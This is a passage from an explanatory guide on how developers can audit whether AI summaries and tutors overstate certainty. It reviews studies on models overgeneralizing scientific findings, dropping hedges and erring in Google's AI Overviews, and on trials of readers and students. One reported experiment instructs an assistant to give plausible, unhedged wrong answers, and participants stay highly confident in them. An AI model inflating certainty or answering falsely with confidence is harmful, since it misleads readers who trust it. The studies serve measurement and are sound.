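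One abstract, for example, reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two doses, improved blood-sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 model called dulaglutide an effective and safe treatment option for them, without mentioning the doses or the 26-week period.

The clearest comparison uses 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which contained a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one, both with a plain request and with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. Only some models received the added instruction.

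| Summaries by | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 | 51% | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 | 89% | 93% |

The instruction backfired for every model that received it except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones.

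Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with experts who had summarized the 100 full articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were about as cautious as the articles. For GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek together, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high as for the experts. The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds ratios exaggerate differences in probability when events are common. Llama 3.3's odds, for example, were 39 times those of the original abstracts, although its rate of generalized conclusions was only about four and a half times as high (89% against 20%). The comparison with experts also left out the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the abstracts. Press officers might have been less careful than specialists writing for doctors.

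The definition of overgeneralization is debatable too. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch calls Peters and Chin-Yee's study careful but is cautious about its conclusions. Some of the changes the study counted are slight. In one of its examples, an abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek wrote "is associated" for the same group. Few readers would be more confident in the finding because of that change. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether the broader claims were true, so their rates measure how often models went beyond the text, not how often they misled readers.

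### Newer models

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested newer models and measured certainty directly. They had models rewrite 397 single-sentence scientific findings, either as a paraphrase or as news for *The New York Times*, and ran the same kind of test on 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether each rewrite or its original expressed more certainty. It wasn't told which text was the original.

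The news rewrites changed most. These are the results for the largest model that Belem and colleagues tested from each of three companies:

| News rewrites by | More certain than the source | Less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |

Belem and colleagues conclude that most models raise certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lower it, but GPT-5.4 lowered it more often than it raised it on this task. Larger Claude models raised certainty less often than smaller ones, but larger Gemini models did not. Journalists' news stories about the same findings were more or less certain than the originals 24% of the time. This is only a rough benchmark, because the journalists weren't working to the same instructions.

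Rates were lower when models worked on whole documents. Five smaller models raised the certainty of 11% to 23% of the claims in 500 academic abstracts, 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In full radiology reports, only 2% to 5% of claims changed at all. These figures are less reliable because nobody has checked the automatic matching of claims against human judgment on a large scale.

Errors can also build up when AI rewrites text that AI has already rewritten. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite.

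In medicine, a summary that overstates certainty can change a patient's care, since "possible pneumonia" may call for another scan and "pneumonia" for treatment. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) asked three models to summarize 1,200 clinical documents, containing 9,184 claims, for clinicians or rewrite them for patients. The models dropped about half of the claims or more. Of the claims that remained, 34% to 46% kept their original level of certainty, and 38% to 45% became definite statements. Rewrites for patients, who are less able to check them, were worse than summaries for clinicians.

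These numbers are approximate. Software extracted the claims, and reviewers who checked 891 of them judged 82% correct. About a third of the claims were plain denials, such as "no pneumonia", which had no hedge to lose. The models were GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models are now available. Still, when Du and colleagues asked Gemini to classify the certainty of single claims, it was right 78% of the time, which suggests that the problem isn't a failure to understand hedges.

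### Putting probabilities into words

Sometimes the source gives its uncertainty as a number, and the model has to put it into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts of events such as floods, each a list of 100 probabilities. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. These are separate judgments, because a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 30%.

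The researchers scored the models from 0 to 1 on whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers, and took points off for phrases that a model never used. On likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and the next best model 0.78. GPT-5.4's phrases were also close to the meanings that experts give them, with an average error of 8 percentage points. On the certainty of the forecast, no model scored above 0.40, and all of them relied on middling phrases such as "somewhat certain".

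The test may explain part of that failure. When the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of each forecast instead of the amount of data it represented, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57. The forecasts were also all fairly precise, with standard deviations of at most about 7 percentage points, so a careful person might not have called any of them "completely uncertain" either.

When a chatbot answers from its own knowledge, there may be no source to compare its wording with, but a developer can compare how confident the answers sound with how often they are right. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, paid people to rate how confident 10,000 hedged sentences sounded, from 0 to 100, and used the ratings to train a small model that scores new sentences. They used this model to score answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual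 questions from OpenAI on which GPT-5 mini is right about 20% of the time. The expected calibration error of GPT-5 mini's wording, which is the average gap between how confident its answers sounded and how often they were right, was 0.48. It fell to 0.34 when the prompt included an instruction to hedge if unsure.

The ratings show that people interpret hedges differently. After the researchers removed ratings far from those of their most reliable participants, only 1,622 of the 10,000 sentences still had three ratings. Even if a summary keeps the word "probably", two readers may form different ideas of how likely the claim is.

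### Errors in Google's AI Overviews

The summaries that most people see are probably Google's AI Overviews, which appear above its search results. At the request of *The New York Times*, the AI start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches using questions from the SimpleQA benchmark and compared the Overviews with the benchmark's answers. According to Search Engine Land, 85% were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to a newer model, Gemini 3.

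Oumi also checked whether the linked web pages supported the answers. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times*, Oumi called a correct answer "ungrounded" if the pages didn't fully support it. The ungrounded share of correct answers rose from 37% to 56%. Combined with the accuracy rates, this means the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. A reader who clicked through to check a true statement would therefore more often have found that the pages didn't fully support it.

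Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, quotes a Google spokesperson who said the analysis had "serious holes" and didn't reflect what people really search for, and reports Google's complaint that SimpleQA itself contains mistakes. The objection about searches is strongest against the headline number, which Chandler calculated by assuming that half of Google's 5 trillion searches a year show an Overview and applying the 9% error rate. If everyday searches are easier than SimpleQA questions, the true number could be much lower.

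beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* quotes the *Times* on technologists who find the Overviews reasonably accurate, and on others who worry that the average person may not realize that they need checking. Whether 91% accuracy is good enough also depends on how confident readers are. A reader who was 100% sure of every answer would have been overconfident by 9 points on these questions, while one who was 90% sure would have been about right. Oumi would also need to grade the wording of the answers to show which level of confidence the Overviews encourage.

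### Running the audit

A developer should sample the kinds of documents that users will actually summarize, including many that express uncertainty. Belem and colleagues chose half of their radiology sentences because they contained a hedge, and Du and colleagues favored documents with several levels of certainty. Favoring such documents finds errors efficiently but probably makes them look more common than they are in ordinary use, so a random sample is also worth grading.

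The summaries should come from the finished product, with its own instructions and settings, because small changes to these have unpredictable effects. Peters and Chin-Yee got fewer overgeneralizations when they set the models' temperature (how much their output varies) to zero, but Belem and colleagues found more distortion at that setting. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies backfired in one study. When Du and colleagues told models to preserve hedges, the share of claims that kept their certainty in summaries for clinicians rose from about 44% to about 60%.

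Next, the graders split each source and summary into claims and match them up, noting omitted and invented claims separately. A computer search for hedge words can speed this up but needs a broad list. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection (2026)* reports that when AI summarized Japanese YouTube videos, conversational hedges disappeared while formal ones increased slightly, so a search for formal hedges alone would have missed the loss. Variants also need careful grouping. Under the grouping instructions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence? (2026)*, "suggests" and "suggesting" are merged, but "not certain" and "uncertain" stay separate.

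Graders then rate the strength of each claim on a fixed scale, such as the four-point scale in the migraine example, ideally without knowing which text is the source. They need to rate scope separately, because "the drug helped these patients" and "the drug helps everyone" can both be stated as fact.

For the summary as a whole, developers can use a published checklist. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a language model write 30 questions for judging whether a summary is faithful. Six of them concern certainty. In shortened form:

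- Does the summary present as certain something that is tentative or conditional in the source?
- Does it add words of confidence or precision, such as "proves" or "exactly", that the source doesn't justify?
- Do its probabilities and frequencies match the source in size and wording?
- Does it omit hedges, such as "may" or "appears to"?
- Does it credit claims to the same people and studies, instead of to a broader consensus?
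- Does it turn a hypothesis or preliminary finding into an established fact?

Answering "yes" is a bad sign on four of these questions and a good sign on the ones about probabilities and credit, so one group needs to be reverse-scored before anyone averages the scores. Only the question about probabilities would reliably catch a summary that states less certainty than its source, and none of the 30 questions covers a missing effect size. A developer should add questions for both problems. The list also includes a useful question about omitted limitations.

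Sheth and colleagues had a model score each summary on all 30 questions, and trained a small program on English examples to turn the scores into a verdict. On news summaries in eight other languages, the verdicts had an average accuracy of 75% against human judgments, on a measure where guessing gets 50%. The checklist is therefore useful for finding summaries that need a closer look, but it doesn't replace human graders.

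Two people should grade some of the same claims independently. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far their agreement exceeds chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. If the summary keeps the source's level of certainty for most claims, two graders might agree on 80% of all claims by chance. If they actually agreed on 90%, kappa would be only (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5.

Peters and Chin-Yee's coders reached agreement scores of 0.79 to 0.95 because they were looking for features that are easy to spot, such as tense. The 129 people who checked a sample for Belem and colleagues judged which of two texts sounded more certain, and their agreement was only about 0.25 on a similar measure. Written rules make grading more consistent, but they can also lead graders to count changes that hardly matter, such as "was" becoming "is". If graders are judging by overall impression, several should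 rate each pair and the developer should average their ratings.

A language model can do most of the grading if its grades agree with people's on a sample. In Belem and colleagues' check, GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human judgment better than a typical individual did. But models may miss overstatements in the summaries they grade. *Generics in science communication (2026)* found that models rated scientific conclusions, including sweeping ones, higher than both laypeople and experts did.

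Finally, the developer counts upward and downward shifts separately, because they would cancel out in an average. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve certainty, upward and downward shifts roughly balanced, but about 40% of the rewrites changed the level of certainty. If 10% of 400 claims shift upward, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, or wider if the errors cluster in a few summaries.

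### What the text can't reveal

The audit only compares a summary with its source, so a faithful summary of an exaggerated paper will pass. Such papers may be common. Peters and Chin-Yee classified 54% of the 200 original abstracts as containing a generalized conclusion, but they didn't check how many of these conclusions the evidence supported.

A faithful summary may also leave readers overconfident because it is easier to read than the original. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed 69 people with a background in machine learning or statistics three versions of research abstracts: the original, one edited by an AI, and one written by an AI from the full paper. Participants were confident that they could tell the versions apart, but they couldn't do so reliably. They rated the edited abstracts highest for clarity and trustworthiness. The study didn't test whether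 they became too sure of the findings, but it suggests that editing can raise trust in research that hasn't changed. An audit of the summary's claims wouldn't detect this overconfidence, so the developer also has to measure how sure readers are after reading it.

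## Testing readers of AI summaries

To measure how confident people are after reading a summary, a developer has to ask them questions about it and have them estimate how likely each of their answers is to be right.

### The basic experiment

In the simplest version, the developer randomly assigns each participant to read the source, the AI summary or both. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in their calibration probably comes from what they read. Comparing summary readers with source readers shows the effect of replacing the source with a summary, as when somebody reads an AI Overview without opening any of the linked pages. Comparing people who read both with people who read only the source shows the effect of adding a summary, as when a student reads a chapter and then a study guide.

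Someone who has read only the source, not the summary, should write the questions. Otherwise the test may cover only what the summary kept. For the invented migraine trial, two true-or-false statements might be "The trial showed that the drug works by reducing inflammation" and "People on the drug had at least three fewer migraine days a month." Both are false, because the paper offers inflammation only as a possibility and the benefit was a day and a half. People who read the overstated summary would probably mark the first statement true with near certainty. The summary gave no figure for the benefit, so a well-calibrated reader would report about 50% confidence on the second. The first question tests whether the summary misled readers, and the second tests whether they recognize that it didn't give them the answer.

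The developer also has to decide whether participants can look back at the text while they answer. Testing them without the text is closer to what happens when a reader repeats a claim to a friend from memory.

Suppose people who read the source answer 70% of the questions correctly and people who read the summary answer 60% correctly, with an average confidence of 75% in both groups. The source readers are overconfident by 5 points and the summary readers by 15, but a developer who checked only whether summaries raise confidence would find no problem. If the summary readers' average confidence were 65%, they would still have learned less, but they would be no more overconfident than the source readers.

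Each published experiment covers part of this design. Most measured what readers understood or how they felt about the text, and few asked how sure readers were of their answers.

### Does a clearer summary help readers understand?

Simplified science may give readers false confidence if they mistake an easy text for an easy subject. *From Complexity to Clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) compared lay summaries that GPT-4 wrote from the abstracts of papers in the journal *PNAS* with the lay summaries the papers' own researchers wrote. In one experiment, 274 people read some of each kind and rated how much they had understood on a seven-point scale. Their ratings were about 1.5 points higher for the AI's summaries. In a second experiment, with 250 people and more papers, the difference was about 1 point.

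The second experiment also tested whether people's feeling of understanding was justified. After each summary, participants answered a multiple-choice question and described the study in their own words. Two language models graded the descriptions without being told which version the person had read. People did better after reading the AI's summaries, most clearly in their written descriptions, so their actual understanding rose along with their feeling of understanding.

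Markowitz didn't ask how sure people were of their answers, and the ratings and test scores are on different scales, so we can't tell whether the feeling rose more than the understanding. The design also made a gain more likely. The experiments used the pairs of summaries in which the AI's use of common words differed most from the researchers'. A language model then wrote the multiple-choice questions so that either summary contained the answer, so people couldn't lose points on them because the AI's summary had left something out. Participants also tended to think that the AI's summaries were the human ones, so those who distrust AI would have had little reason to read them more carefully.

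Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, also found that AI summaries improved understanding. Fifty Americans with no medical training completed the study, in which they read about Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence. Each person read experts' summaries of three reviews. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot at least three questions about the abstract and then read a summary the AI wrote with those questions in mind. Their average comprehension score was 9.03 with the experts' summaries and 9.83 with the personalized ones. Twenty-seven people did better with the personalized summaries and 13 did worse.

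Participants also rated the personalized summaries higher on all nine qualities they were asked about, including how well the summaries explained unfamiliar ideas and how faithful they seemed to the research. But these ratings had almost no relation to comprehension, with no correlation stronger than 0.08. With 50 people and many perfect scores, the study could have missed a modest relationship, but its results still give developers a reason not to rely on satisfaction ratings instead of testing comprehension.

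Chan and colleagues didn't measure confidence in answers either. They also can't tell how much of the gain came from personalization, because people always read the experts' summaries first and spent extra time on the other reviews while talking to the chatbot. They cite an earlier evaluation by Guo and others in which readers rated AI and human summaries about equally but understood the human ones better. If how well readers thought they had understood followed those ratings, readers of the AI summaries would have been more overconfident.

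Personalization may also add claims that readers can't check. In a separate test, Chan and colleagues had models tailor summaries to participants' profiles or past questions, then used GPT-5.2 to check the added explanations against passages from medical papers. When GPT-5.2 wrote the summaries, the passages supported 64% of the explanations in ordinary summaries but only 49% to 54% in tailored ones. Some of the unsupported explanations may be true, since GPT-5.2 checked each against only five short passages. But readers in the main experiment rated the personalized summaries as more faithful than the experts' summaries.

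### What readers lose when a summary replaces the text

Etkin, Etkin and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*, which used questions written about the full text. They gave 195 people aged 18 to 22 reading passages from the ACT, an American college admissions exam. Everyone read one passage without help and four with different AI tools, in random order. One tool replaced the passage with a summary. Participants then answered the exam's ten questions without being able to look back.

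On average, participants answered about 69% of the questions correctly after reading the passage and 62% after reading the summary. Before the experiment, Etkin and colleagues predicted that the summary would save time without changing the scores.

Etkin and colleagues' main finding is that people who scored below the median on the passage without AI did better with a summary, rising from 44.9% to 55.4%, while the rest did worse, falling from 82.5% to 66.5%. Much of this could be regression to the mean, because the researchers used the same ten questions to sort people into groups and as the baseline.

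Fortunately, they also sorted people by their scores on the SAT or ACT, which most had taken years earlier.

| Participants | Read the passage | Read the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Higher admissions test scores | 76.5% | 67.6% |
| Lower admissions test scores | 66.2% | 61.5% |
| Never took the test | 62.1% | 56.8% |

All three groups did worse with the summary, but only the skilled readers' drop is too large to attribute to chance. The results don't support the claim that summaries help weaker readers.

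Etkin and colleagues asked participants how effective and enjoyable each tool was, but not how confident they were in their answers or what score they expected. Stronger and weaker readers gave similar ratings, but these were about how much the AI helped, not how much people had understood. The experiment shows that skilled readers lost information when a summary replaced the text, but not whether they noticed. They may well not have, because a short summary can seem complete to someone who has never seen the original.

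Differences in the questions probably explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Markowitz asked only about material in both versions, and Chan and colleagues used questions that readers could answer from the summary alone. Those tests show whether people understand what a summary includes. The ACT questions also cover what it leaves out, which matters more if people rely on the summary instead of the source.

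### Confidence in answers from an AI that turns deceptive

Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, measured confidence after every answer. They had 917 people in the United States and Britain answer 8,253 questions about YouTube videos on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympics, and the loss of the Titan submersible. In each of three rounds, participants got three videos and three questions, such as how long after the museum opened the robbery took place. Half of the participants got videos of under a minute, and the other half got videos of one to five minutes.

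The researchers randomly divided people into three groups. The first could only watch the videos. The second could also question an AI assistant, based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that had processed the same videos. The third had the same assistant for two rounds, but in the last round the researchers instructed it to give wrong answers that were plausible, specific and unhedged. Participants could watch as much as they liked. They typed each answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5, and software recorded whether they had watched more than half of the video segment containing the answer.

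These are the approximate shares of correct answers for the longer videos:

| | Watched the relevant part | Didn't watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful AI | 93% | 85% |
| Deceptive AI | 81% | 17% |

With the shorter videos, too, accuracy fell to around 20% among people who had the deceptive AI and hadn't watched the relevant part. Average confidence was still about 4.5 out of 5 in every group. It was slightly lower when people hadn't watched the relevant part, but hardly depended on whether they had a helpful AI, a deceptive one or none.

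An average confidence rating of 4.5 on a five-point scale can't be right both for people who are correct 85% of the time and for people who are correct 17% of the time. The rating alone doesn't show that anybody was overconfident, but if we treat the scale as running evenly from 0 to 100%, 4.5 means about 88%. On that reading, people who skipped the video and had the helpful AI had about the right level of confidence, and those with the deceptive AI were overconfident by about 70 points.

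The people who had no AI and hadn't watched the relevant part were also overconfident, by nearly 40 points. They must have answered from memory, by guessing or from other parts of the videos, and they got only half of the questions right. For people like them, the helpful AI seems to have improved calibration by raising accuracy to match the confidence they already had. This comparison isn't fully random, because participants chose whether to watch, and the more careful ones probably watched more.

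People relied on the assistant more as the study went on. With the longer videos and the helpful AI, 37% of answers in the first round came from people who had only asked the AI, rising to 59% by the third round. Some people seem to have become suspicious of the deceptive AI. In the last round, people asked the AI and then watched the relevant part of the video for 15.7% of answers with the deceptive AI and 7.9% with the helpful one on short videos, and for 13.8% and 9.9% on long ones. On short videos, the helpful AI saved people time, but the deceptive one did not. A developer who recorded only average confidence would miss these signs of doubt, so it would help to record what people check as well.

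The fall to 17% came from a deceptive assistant that was wrong in about nine answers out of ten, so it doesn't estimate how often people will be wrong in everyday use. The helpful assistant was right in 84% to 97% of answers, depending on the round and the group, and a developer would need to weight the results by the product's real error rate. People had also just seen the assistant do well for two rounds, and Møller and colleagues stress that their result depends on the trust this built up. They measured confidence only in answers people gave while the videos and the AI were still available. They didn't test what people remembered afterwards, so the study can't show whether the AI led people to overestimate their own knowledge.

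### Summaries of debated questions

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results about debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one that emphasized either benefits or harms, placed at the top or in the middle of the page.

Summaries about benefits made people's attitudes more favorable and summaries about harms made them less favorable, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with people who saw no summary. Summaries about harms also weakened people's intentions to act and their support for policies, though slightly less. Summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either. Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes, though the difference was clear only for summaries about harms.

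Confidence was not a main outcome, and nobody could score its calibration without an answer key. Some error was still detectable. The two groups moved in opposite directions on the same issues, so at least one moved away from whichever view the evidence supports. A developer could learn more by adding factual questions with known answers, such as whether most large trials found a benefit, and asking people how sure they are.

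Some people seem to have discounted the summaries because they came from an AI. Summaries about benefits had more effect on people who trusted AI more, and on people who knew less about the issue. But summaries about harms changed attitudes by about the same amount regardless of how much people trusted AI.

### When readers notice that they have learned less

The video study suggests that people are slow to notice when an AI has misled them, but marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun found that people may notice when an AI has taught them less. Their paper reports seven experiments in which 10,462 people learned about a topic from either a language model's synthesis or an ordinary web search, according to the abstract quoted in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025).

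Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow* reports that people used ChatGPT or Google to learn about a topic, wrote advice on it for a friend, and then estimated how much they had learned. Those who had used the chatbot wrote less informative advice, according to human judges and text-analysis software. They also estimated that they had learned less, and PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* reports that they said they had learned fewer new things. So the group that learned less also thought it had learned less.

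The pattern held when both groups received the same facts in different formats, when Melumad and Yun compared standard Google results with Google's AI Overviews, and when the AI's answer came with web links. In *Learning with AI falls short compared to old-fashioned web search*, Melumad explains that people who had read a summary were not motivated to go on to the sources. Møller and colleagues, however, cite experiments in which chatbots taught people about politics roughly as well as a Google search did.

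Melumad and Yun's result doesn't show that the chatbot users were well calibrated. Participants rated their learning on a scale instead of predicting a test score, so we can't tell whether their ratings fell far enough. People who learned half as much but felt they had learned only 10% less would still be overconfident. The researchers also judged depth of knowledge partly from people's own reports, so their measures of actual and perceived learning overlap.

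People may have noticed the difference because they wrote their advice before rating what they had learned. Writing out an explanation also lowered people's ratings of their own understanding in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments on zippers and can openers. Running out of things to tell a friend gives people direct evidence of how little they know, which they don't get from typing "30 minutes" into a box because the AI gave that answer. Most people who read a summary at home don't then write about it, so their self-assessments may be less accurate than those in the study. A developer could test this by having half the participants rate their learning before they write and half afterwards.

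A master's thesis offers some support for this explanation. Klopukh (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, asked 273 students at the University of Maryland to read six science passages for five minutes each and predict how many of 100 multiple-choice questions on each passage they would get right. The students then spent another five minutes on each passage. One group reread it. A second group had the passage alongside a ChatGPT study guide that summarized it as an outline. A third group had the same guide with 20 gaps, which they filled by choosing words from a menu. Everyone predicted their scores again and then took a test with 13 questions per passage.

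| Second five minutes | Overconfidence of first prediction | Overconfidence of second prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 5 points | 11 points |
| Passage and study guide | 8 points | 15 points |
| Passage and study guide with gaps | 6 points | 6 points |

The three groups' test scores were about the same, so the differences come from the students' predictions. Students who read the ordinary study guide and students who reread the passage both became more confident, and the small difference between these two groups could be chance. Without the rereading group, Klopukh might have mistaken the effect of seeing the material twice, which makes it feel more familiar, for an effect of the AI. Any trial that adds a summary to a source needs a comparison group that spends the same time on the source alone.

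Students who filled in the gaps did not raise their predictions, and they were less overconfident than both other groups. They were also somewhat better at predicting which passages they would do well on, though the evidence is weaker. Choosing the words probably showed them what they hadn't learned.

The students took only one test, at the end, so the first column compares an early prediction with a later score. If the students learned something from a second reading, they were more overconfident after the first reading than the table shows. The comparison between groups in the second column doesn't have this problem. But all of Klopukh's students had read the whole passage and could still see it beside the guide, so a developer whose product replaces the source would need to add a group that sees only the summary.

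## Testing students taught by an AI tutor

People usually read a summary for its information, but students work with a tutor so they can later manage without one. The score that matters is therefore the one they get without help. An AI can raise a score students get with help, such as a homework mark, either by teaching them or by doing the work for them.

Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomized experiments with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading. People did better while they had AI help, but they then did worse without it and were more likely to give up.

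According to ZDNet Korea's *AI로 숙제하니 점수 18%↑…그런데 시험 성적은 20% 곤두박질* (2026), researchers at Stockholm University and the University of Hong Kong followed 26,811 students for 30 months. After students started using generative AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their exam scores fell by 20%. A student who judged their progress by homework marks would have grown more confident while learning less. An observational study like this can't rule out other causes of the drop in exam scores as well as an experiment can.

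Bastani and colleagues compared three ways of practicing in Turkish high-school mathematics classes. Some students used a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some used a guarded version that offered teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and some used their textbook and notes. According to *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026), students with the plain chatbot learned less than those with the textbook. The guardrails removed this loss, but students with the guarded tutor learned no more than those with the textbook. On later tests, they scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than students with the plain chatbot, enough to move an average student to about the 57th percentile. A student who felt sure that the guarded tutor had taught them more than the textbook would have been mistaken.

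### Asking students what they have learned

To measure students' judgments of learning, researchers may ask whether they agree that the lesson prepared them well, have them rate their knowledge from 0 to 10, or have them estimate how many test questions they will get right. Only this estimate can be compared directly with the test score.

A student's prediction of how they will do on a test depends on what kind of test they expect. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), a paper on explainer videos, argues that people can't predict their performance on a task they don't know. A student who expects multiple-choice questions and then has to write an explanation may do worse than predicted without having misjudged what they know. Showing students a sample question before they make the prediction reduces this problem.

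Students' confidence ratings can also depend on what they did just before. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one phenomenon can expose people's overestimates of how well they understand an unrelated one. A quiz or writing exercise placed before the confidence question can therefore make a tutor look less harmful than it is, by lowering students' confidence.

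Satisfaction surveys can't replace testing what students have learned. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) looked at ten recent papers that tested educational AI systems with real students. Nine relied on satisfaction surveys and students' own reports of how much they had learned. In a separate set of conversations in which students rated each reply, they found no correlation between satisfaction and whether the exchange served its teaching purpose.

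### The steps of the test

A developer could run the test like this:

1. Give all students a short test on the topic, without help, to measure what they already know.
2. Randomly give half of them the tutor and the other half the materials they would normally use, for the same amount of time. Save the tutor's conversations.
3. Take the tutor and the materials away, show one sample question, and ask, "What percentage of questions like this would you get right today, without help? And a week from now?"
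4. Give a test of new questions, then ask students how many they think they got right.
5. A week later, give another test of new questions, again without help and preferably without warning.
6. Calculate each group's overconfidence about each day's test, and compare the two groups.

Here are invented results for next week's test:

| | Tutor | Textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Homework, with help | 90% | 70% |
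| Unaided score, same day | 66% | 60% |
| Predicted score in a week | 75% | 62% |
| Unaided score a week later | 55% | 52% |
| Overconfidence about next week | +20 points | +10 points |

The tutor's students learned slightly more but were also more overconfident. Testing students only on the same day would have made the tutor's benefit look twice as large as it was a week later.

Researchers need to make sure students get no help on the unaided test. Asher and colleagues tested people online and excluded ten who failed a check of their typing for signs of AI use. Supervision doesn't fully prevent cheating. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had two people watching each computer lab, but students who had been allowed to use AI while studying were more likely to admit breaking the rules on the test that followed. Leaving out those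 who admitted it cut the estimated benefit of AI from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Cheating can also hide overconfidence, because a student who predicts a score of 80% and reaches it by looking up answers will seem well calibrated.

Researchers can read saved conversations to check whether students used the tutor as its designers intended. Kobler and colleagues analyzed 12,650 messages from four courses and found that students mainly used the tools to get answers. When a tool was optional, students saved it for deadlines, and 59% of a semester's use fell in a single exam week. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools. Students used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Paid volunteers in a quiet lab may use the same product much more carefully.

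### A chatbot that helped without raising confidence

Contractor and Reyes ran a similar experiment in spring 2025 with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College. They randomly assigned each student an unfamiliar topic, either blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. The students averaged 30% on a first test of five multiple-choice questions. They then had up to 35 minutes to study their topic and write an essay of about 500 words.

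Some labs allowed AI and provided a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, which about 70% of students in those labs used. The other labs allowed only ordinary sources such as Google, Wikipedia and the college library. Afterwards, students rated their knowledge and answered five new questions without help. About a week later, they took a ten-question test and wrote another essay, again without help. They hadn't known there would be more tests. Correct answers and better essays earned them tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

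Where Contractor and Reyes report an estimated effect of AI, the AI group's figure below is the other group's average plus that effect.

| | No AI | AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the first test | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| Score a week later | 50.0% | 53.9% |
| Self-rated knowledge after studying (0 to 10) | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Students' estimates of their second score | 37.8% | 37.2% |
| Students' estimates of what AI added to it | 25.5 points | 3.0 points |

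Students who could use AI did better immediately and probably a week later, though the later gain could be due to chance. Graders who didn't know which group an essay came from also rated the AI group's later, unaided essays about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, but that gain could be due to chance too. Yet after studying, the AI group felt no more knowledgeable or skilled than the other group, though they reported enjoying the work more.

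Both groups also underestimated their scores on the second test, estimating about 37% when the overall average was 51%. Guessing may explain much of this gap. If each question had four options, a student who knew 37% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 53%. A student who counts only the answers they were sure of would then seem underconfident, even if they judged their own knowledge accurately. Asking students to include lucky guesses in their estimates would avoid this.

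The two groups disagreed most about how much the AI helped. Each student estimated how many questions they would have answered correctly if they had been in the other group. Students without AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points, six and a half times the measured effect of 3.9. People similarly overestimate how much time AI will save them. Some of these students may have imagined having the AI during the test, when neither group had it. Students in the AI group thought it had added 3.0 points, close to the measured effect.

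That accuracy may be partly due to what students were asked, because 3.9 points is less than half a question on a ten-question test, and many students in the AI group answered that AI had made no difference. They also thought that AI had raised other students' scores by 11.2 points. If they had learned from experience how little it adds, they should have expected the same for their classmates. They may instead have been reluctant to credit the AI for their own scores. On average, they judged the AI's contribution well but underestimated their total scores by 14 points or more, so a developer needs to ask about both.

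### A tutor that asks questions

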